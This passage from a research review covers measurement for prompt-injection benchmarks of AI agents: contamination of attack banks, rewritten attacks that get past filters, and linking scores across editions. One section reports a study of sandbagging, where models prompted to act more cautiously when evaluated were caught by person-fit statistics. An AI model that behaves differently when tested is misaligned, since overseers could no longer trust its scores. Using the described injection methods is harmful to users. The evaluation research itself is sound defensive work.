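Resistance on AgentDojo overstates resistance elsewhere, but contamination isn't the only possible reason. The newer attacks may be stronger. An undefended model failed 51.2% of the DTaP cases, so the defence did help there. The delayed attacks exploit a different weakness, because the planted instruction takes effect only once it is part of the conversation history and no longer arrives as outside data.

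The evidence that large commercial models were trained on published attacks is weaker. Li, Wen and colleagues believe that the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families have "likely been trained on" common templates such as AgentDojo's default attack, and partly for this reason they used older models for their main results, but they don't test the idea. In *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a template familiar from earlier benchmarks had an ASR of 1.2% on GPT-5, while five others had ASRs of 33% to 59%. Training on the familiar template could explain the gap, but its ASR was also only 1.2% on GPT-4.1 and 3.7% on Qwen3-4B, a much weaker model, so it may just be a weak attack. Another of the six, the "important" template, had an ASR of 51% on GPT-5. If it is a version of AgentDojo's default attack, as its name suggests, this result is evidence against Li, Wen and colleagues' conjecture.

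Rewritten attacks also expose weaknesses that AgentDojo's fixed ones miss. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that the fixed attack never succeeded against two target models, while attacks from specially trained attacker models succeeded in all four of AgentDojo's applications. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, using only reports of which ones had worked. The PIGuard filter had stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. These attackers adapted to their targets, so the increase reflects their extra skill as well as any contamination. Defences that track where information comes from resisted the rewritten attacks much better. They don't depend on an attack's wording, so exposure to the published attacks would help them little.

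Some training does protect against new attacks. *SecPO* describes a defence trained without any examples of agents at work. The defence stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo and AgentDyn and failed only 4 of the 123 DTaP cases. Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on attacks in 60 generated environments. They built no training cases from AgentDojo, but the model's ASR on it still fell from 29.2% to 18.3%. Training on public attacks therefore doesn't prove that the resulting score is misleading.

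### Person-fit statistics

A tester who doesn't know which attacks have leaked can look for odd patterns in an agent's results. An agent that withstands strong attacks but fails weak ones doesn't fit the response model, even if its overall score looks ordinary. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable such a pattern is. The most common one, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the agent's results at its estimated θ:

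l = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

As before, xⱼ is 1 if the agent withstood attack j, and Pⱼ is its predicted chance of doing so. Subtracting the expected value of l from l and dividing by the standard deviation of l gives l_z. An l_z near zero is normal, and a large negative l_z means the results fit the model badly.

In a hypothetical example, the Rasch model predicts that an agent will withstand each of ten weak attacks 90% of the time and each of ten strong ones 30% of the time. If the agent withstands nine weak and three strong attacks, l_z is zero. If it withstands seven weak and five strong, the total is still 12, so the model gives the same θ, but l_z falls to −2.5. An agent that had learned a few of the strong attacks from a public list could produce the second pattern.

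Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on sandbagging (deliberately behaving differently in a test than in ordinary use). They told chat models in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models got this instruction for every request, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The instruction made the models look safer than they were, as contamination would. The test used 196 HarmBench items and a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of 171 unaltered models.

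| Extra caution applied to | Runs flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| The weakest category of harm | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

Uniform caution is hard to spot because it looks like a higher θ. The researchers therefore gave each model a 40-item test and compared the resulting θ with its past θ, which caught 84% of the uniform runs. The two checks together caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. These rates come from only about 30 runs of each kind, and using both checks produces more false alarms than using either one alone.

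These were prompted chat models on HarmBench, not contaminated agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect prompted models to be easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour. Comparing θ with its past values is also much less useful for detecting contamination. The comparison works when the model is supposed to be unchanged, but developers hope a new version will have a higher θ, so a rise could mean real improvement, contamination or both.

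Person-fit can also miss contamination if every attack in the bank is public and the model has trained on all of them, because the model's results may then look like those of a more resistant agent. An uncontaminated agent could also get a low l_z because it has a real weakness to urgent notices or because the judge often misreads its refusals. If 5% of audited models were contaminated and the check caught 90% of them, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean that about two thirds of the flagged models were clean.

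To show that person-fit statistics detect contamination, researchers would have to contaminate some agents deliberately. They could train copies of an agent on known shares of the public attacks, train another copy to resist attacks broadly, and give one no extra training. They would then test every copy on a mix of public and new attacks. A useful statistic would flag the copies trained only on public attacks but not the broadly trained copy. If the tester already knows which attacks are public, directly comparing an agent's results on public and new attacks is likely to be more sensitive than l_z, which measures misfit of any kind.

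### Private banks and public scrutiny

Keeping attacks secret prevents developers from training on the exact items, but according to Angulo and colleagues, it stops only this direct kind of leak. A private attack that uses a familiar template can still be easy to resist for a model that has trained on public examples of that template. Attacks also become less secret with use, because testing a hosted model means sending them to its developer's servers.

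Outsiders can't check a test whose attacks are kept private. Shaw had to read an agent benchmark's code and data to find that it had never delivered most of its attacks. A private test with the same fault could report low attack success rates for years.

Private attackers raise the same problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade was trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing models. Readers know about this possible bias only because the report mentions it, and they cannot measure it.

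Publishing some attacks and keeping the rest private would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. The tester could publish the code, the scoring rules and a random half of the attacks, and let an independent auditor inspect the other half. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the private half beforehand would let anyone confirm later that the tester hadn't changed it. The tester could release the private attacks too once they were no longer needed. Developers could help by stating which public attacks they had trained on, but such disclosure is still rare. Angulo and colleagues had coders examine 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination in their taxonomy, although the coders often disagreed about individual entries.

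Another option is to update the benchmark regularly. Dziemian and colleagues plan to do this with their competition benchmark as attacks and agents change. Each new edition starts out uncontaminated, but its scores can be compared with those from earlier editions only if there is a way to link them, and public attacks that newer models have trained on make poor anchors.

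## Linking scores across model versions and benchmark editions

Suppose an agent scored θ = 1.3 on last year's edition of an attack benchmark, and the agent's next version scores θ = 1.3 on this year's. The two versions may differ in resistance, because the zero and unit of each scale come from that edition's own reference agents. If this year's reference agents are on average half an old unit more resistant than last year's, with the same spread, then 1.3 on the new scale equals 1.8 on the old one. If their spread is also larger, each new unit covers more resistance than an old one.

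Linking converts scores on one scale into scores on another. Equating is a stricter form of linking, in which the conversion must leave test takers with no reason to prefer either test. For example, an exam board might decide that 62 marks on a hard paper are worth 65 on an easier one. Equating requires both tests to measure the same trait with equal precision. New editions of agent benchmarks often add environments and kinds of attack, so testers usually can't do more than link the scores.

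### Common attacks and common agents

Linking two calibrations requires them to have something in common. In the common-item design, the new edition keeps some old attacks as anchors, and the tester runs new agents against them. In the common-agent design, the tester reruns old agents on the new edition, whose attacks can all be new. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links separately calibrated parts of a benchmark through the language models they share. This was easy because every model had answered every question, which human examinees can rarely do. Linking across years this way is harder because some of the old agents may no longer exist.

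Anchor attacks can become weaker as developers train against them. Common agents avoid this problem because a saved copy of an old model can't have trained on attacks that appeared later. But they may be too susceptible to provide much information about a harder edition, and the new environments may suit some of them better than others. If these differences between agents have a standard deviation of 0.5, a link based on four common agents has a standard error of at least 0.25, and lowering that minimum to 0.10 takes 25 agents.

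### Three ways to calculate the link

Mean linking assumes that only the zero point has moved. The analyst subtracts the average new difficulty of the anchors from their average old difficulty and adds the result to every new θ and b. The last two columns of this invented example show what happens if training has weakened the fourth attack.

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new | New difficulty, fourth attack weakened | Old minus new |
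|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

With sound anchors, the shift is 0.5, and the successor's 1.3 becomes 1.8. With common agents, the analyst does the same calculation using the agents' old and new θ instead of the attacks' difficulties.

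Mean–sigma linking also allows the unit to change:

θ_old = A·θ_new + B, where A = SD(b_old)/SD(b_new) and B = mean(b_old) − A·mean(b_new)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties. If the new difficulties were −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, A would be 1.25 and B would be 0.5, so a new θ of 1.3 would become 2.1. The analyst also divides the new discriminations by A, which keeps every predicted probability the same.

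Both methods treat all difficulty estimates as equally precise, although the difficulty of an attack that nearly every agent withstands is hard to estimate. With a = 1, an agent at θ = 0 has a 98.2% chance of withstanding an attack with b = −4 and a 99.8% chance with b = −6. A calibration with few agents could easily produce one value of b instead of the other, and that error of 2 in one of ten anchors would move a mean link by 0.2. Characteristic-curve linking reduces the problem by comparing predicted results. For each trial A and B, a program calculates how many anchors an agent at each θ should withstand, which gives one curve for the old parameters and one for the converted new ones. It keeps the A and B that bring the two curves closest together.

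This method depends on item discrimination estimates, which are unreliable with only 20 or 30 agents, so mean linking is probably safer for samples that small.

### Removing an anchor that has drifted

In the example with the weakened attack, mean linking adds 1.0 to every new θ instead of 0.5, so every agent appears half a unit more resistant than it is. The successor's θ becomes 2.3 instead of 1.8, and its expected ASR on the earlier bank of 100 weak and 100 strong attacks would be 23% instead of 30%. Mean–sigma linking is even further off because the weakened anchor also narrows the spread of the new difficulties, which raises A to 1.58 and the successor's θ to 3.3.

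A drift check compares each anchor's change with the median change. Here the changes are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and the median is 0.5, so the fourth anchor differs from the median by 2.0. The analyst removes it and recalculates the shift from the other three, which gives 0.5 again.

Real estimates are noisier. If each calibration used 29 agents, the gap between the fourth anchor's change and the average of the other three would have a standard error of about 0.8. A drift of 2.0 would probably stand out, but one of 0.5 would not. A small drift in one of 40 anchors does little harm. The greater danger is that developers train on all the public anchors. If that made every anchor one unit weaker, all four changes would be 1.5, the drift check would show no drift, and every agent would look one unit too resistant.

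Keeping anchor attacks private makes them less likely to become weaker against new models. Testing saved copies of old agents on both editions can reveal whether they have. If the anchors imply a shift of 1.5 between editions and the saved agents imply 0.5, the anchors have probably become weaker against new models.

An anchor attack can also become useless for linking without biasing the results. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack failed in all 20 banking cases against each of two 2026 models. An attack that never succeeds against the new agents has no finite difficulty estimate on the new scale, so it can't link that scale to the old one.

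### Changes to AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

AgentDojo began with 629 attack cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, 560 of them in the workspace suite, according to *SecOPD* (2026). All 320 added cases are in that suite, which now has 14 attacker goals instead of six. Its share of the cases has grown from 38% to 59%. A hypothetical agent with an ASR of 10% in the workspace suite and 40% elsewhere would score 29% overall on the old edition and 22% on the new one, even though its resistance had not changed.

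The scoring code has changed too. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* describe a workspace check that sometimes counted an attack as failed even though the agent had carried it out correctly. Later releases fixed more checks and removed inconsistencies between benchmark versions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) found that version 1.2.2 still had a check that should inspect the subject line of a bank transfer but accepts any transfer to the attacker. Fixing it could lower the ASR even if every agent behaved as before.

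The UK AI Security Institute's edition of the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues lists results for two models, each tested in both the original software and the Institute's.

| Model | ASR, original | ASR, institute's edition | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.7% | 31.4% | −0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3% | 8.5% | +0.16 |

The original percentages match 300 and 46 successes in 629 cases, but the standard errors of the newer percentages imply about 950 cases. The attacks therefore seem to have changed along with the software. No single shift can convert one column into the other, because the two changes differ by 0.85, about four standard errors.

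Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tool to the agent's shortlist even if the agent didn't select it. When Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, let GPT-4o choose freely from all the tools, its attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. They also fixed AgentDojo attacks that overwrote information the user's task required, and some overly rigid checks. These fixes raised the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

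If a benchmark revision changes only the scoring, the tester can rescore saved runs under both rules and doesn't need to link the scores, but if it changes what the agent sees, someone has to rerun agents. The revised Agent Security Bench tests whether an injection can make an agent pick the attacker's tool without the software prompting it to. This is different enough from what the original tested that it would be better to start a new scale.

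### Agents that disappear or change

Companies withdraw hosted models, sometimes at short notice. One model version became unavailable partway through *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, recommends repeatedly testing a panel of open-weight models, which testers can store along with their scaffolds. But such a panel may be less resistant to attack than the best commercial agents. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which calibrates language model tests with a reference panel, warns that estimates become poor for models outside the panel's range. It extends the scale by generating new items near such a model's level.

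A hosted model can also change without a change of name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested two ways to detect this with chat models. The first, a 40-item test, could tell apart 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models by their θ on at least one safety benchmark. The other 41 pairs had similar θ but differed on a median of 1,052 items. The second method compared new answers on 500 items with stored answers, and it correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A tester could run a similar check before using a hosted model as a common agent, repeating the runs to measure how much results vary when the model has not changed.

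Upgrading a judge requires the same care. In the essay study, switching to a newer version from the same family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. For attacks, the fixed set would be saved runs with human labels. It should include many successful attacks, because a random sample might contain almost none.

When a release changes both the model and the scaffold, the tester can run the old and new models in both scaffolds. Comparing the four results shows how much of the difference in scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. If the old model is no longer available, testing the new model in both scaffolds isn't enough to separate the two effects, because a scaffold may affect the two models differently.

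### Common scales for capability benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI has linked capability benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a 2PL-like curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as one item. Only about a fifth of the possible scores existed, but the overlap was enough to connect the benchmarks. The researchers fixed the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

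Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI refits all the data together when new results arrive. This avoids having to link scores separately, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a model's score can change even if its own results haven't. Citations of a score therefore need to include its date.

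A similar index for resistance would have less usable data, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and many current agents have attack success rates well below 10%. Epoch AI's index also combines outside results obtained with different scaffolds, which could be a more serious problem for attack results.

Costa examined a smaller link, between two versions of a test by the research organisation METR. The test estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Across the seven models with results on both versions, the slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a twofold difference between models on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold difference on the new one. Mean linking fixes the slope at 1, so it would have missed this difference. The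 calculation treated the old scores as exact, which tends to make a slope too small, so the true slope may be greater.

Seven common models are enough to detect a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, but not a smaller difference. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 common models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing models from across the whole range would reduce that number. Attack benchmarks would probably need at least as many, since few agents fall in the range where the attacks are informative.

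### Maintaining an item bank

CAISI recommends continually improving and expanding shared agent-hijacking tests. To keep scores comparable while the attacks change, testers could maintain a bank in a repeating cycle:

1. **Reserve.** Generate more attacks than the next edition needs and keep a random part private.
2. **Calibrate.** Run the new attacks and the anchors on a panel of agents. Hold the sound anchors' old parameters fixed, so that the new attacks' difficulties come out on the old scale.
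3. **Expose.** Use the attacks in tests, publish some, and record which companies' servers have received the private ones.
4. **Check.** At each edition, look for anchor drift, compare public attacks with fresh ones, test for DIF, and rerun the saved agents.
5. **Retire.** Stop using worn-out attacks as anchors, and publish private ones that are no longer needed.

An attack that has drifted can stay in the reference set with a separate difficulty for newer models, as with DIF. Maintainers should keep the bank's old parameters, code and saved runs in case a later edition reveals a mistake.

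Linking errors accumulate over a chain of editions. If every yearly link has an independent standard error of 0.10, the link between the first and sixth editions has a standard error of 0.22. Keeping some private anchors for several years, or rerunning the original panel, links distant editions directly.

### A minimum report for one comparison

Costa argues that a forecast based on benchmarks should state the benchmark version, linking function, scaffold, judge and computing budget. A comparison of two agents needs much the same information. The invented report below compares the agent with its successor.

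| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems | Two dated model releases, same scaffold and safeguards |
| Difference in θ | 0.50, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.96 |
| Link | Mean linking; 37 of 40 anchors kept; standard error 0.10 |
| Facets sampled | 8 templates, 30 user tasks, 8 tool orders; one scaffold; one attempt per attack |
| Scoring | One judge for both releases; attack text reached the agents in 91% and 94% of runs |
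| Expected ASR on the 200-attack reference set | 38% for the old release, 30% for the new one |
| Software | Benchmark edition, code version and date of the runs |

The interval combines a standard error of 0.15 for each θ with the linking error. With only four anchors, the linking error would be about 0.3, and the interval would run from −0.25 to 1.25. An analyst who left out the linking error would get an interval of 0.08 to 0.92 with either set of anchors and might report an improvement that the data don't establish. The standard errors of θ should also account for the sampled facets. The result applies only to the scaffold tested.

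### Whether evaluators can afford it

Most evaluators can't afford their own calibration. Running 500 attacks once on each of 30 agents takes 15,000 runs, not counting the work of checking the judge and repairing broken environments. A well-funded group could manage this, since Nguyen and colleagues collected 26,220 undefended runs for INFUSE. Adding 100 attacks would take another 3,000 runs, plus the anchor runs.

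A calibrated attack bank is easier to justify if many evaluators share it. Stanford AIMS Lab makes this argument for such banks, which can score new models without another calibration. An evaluator might then need 200 runs for a new agent. Government institutes could plausibly host the bank because they can keep the attacks private and don't sell the models being tested. Costa notes that CAISI has already combined item response models with fixed scaffolds and token budgets to evaluate a DeepSeek model's capabilities.

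Short tests can also track an agent between full evaluations. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a fixed set of 200 items estimated a changing agent's full benchmark score with an average error of about 1.4 percentage points. Calibrating on 14 runs from one day worked as well as calibrating on four weeks of data, though the agent changed little during the study. An error of 1.4 points would be too large for many attack tests. In the browser test, for example, it is more than half of Fable 5.1's 2.64% attack success rate.

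A developer who only wants to know whether a new release is more resistant than the last one can avoid linking. If the old release still runs, the developer can test both on the same fresh attacks, with the same scaffold, judge and number of attempts. This requires two sets of runs but introduces no linking error.
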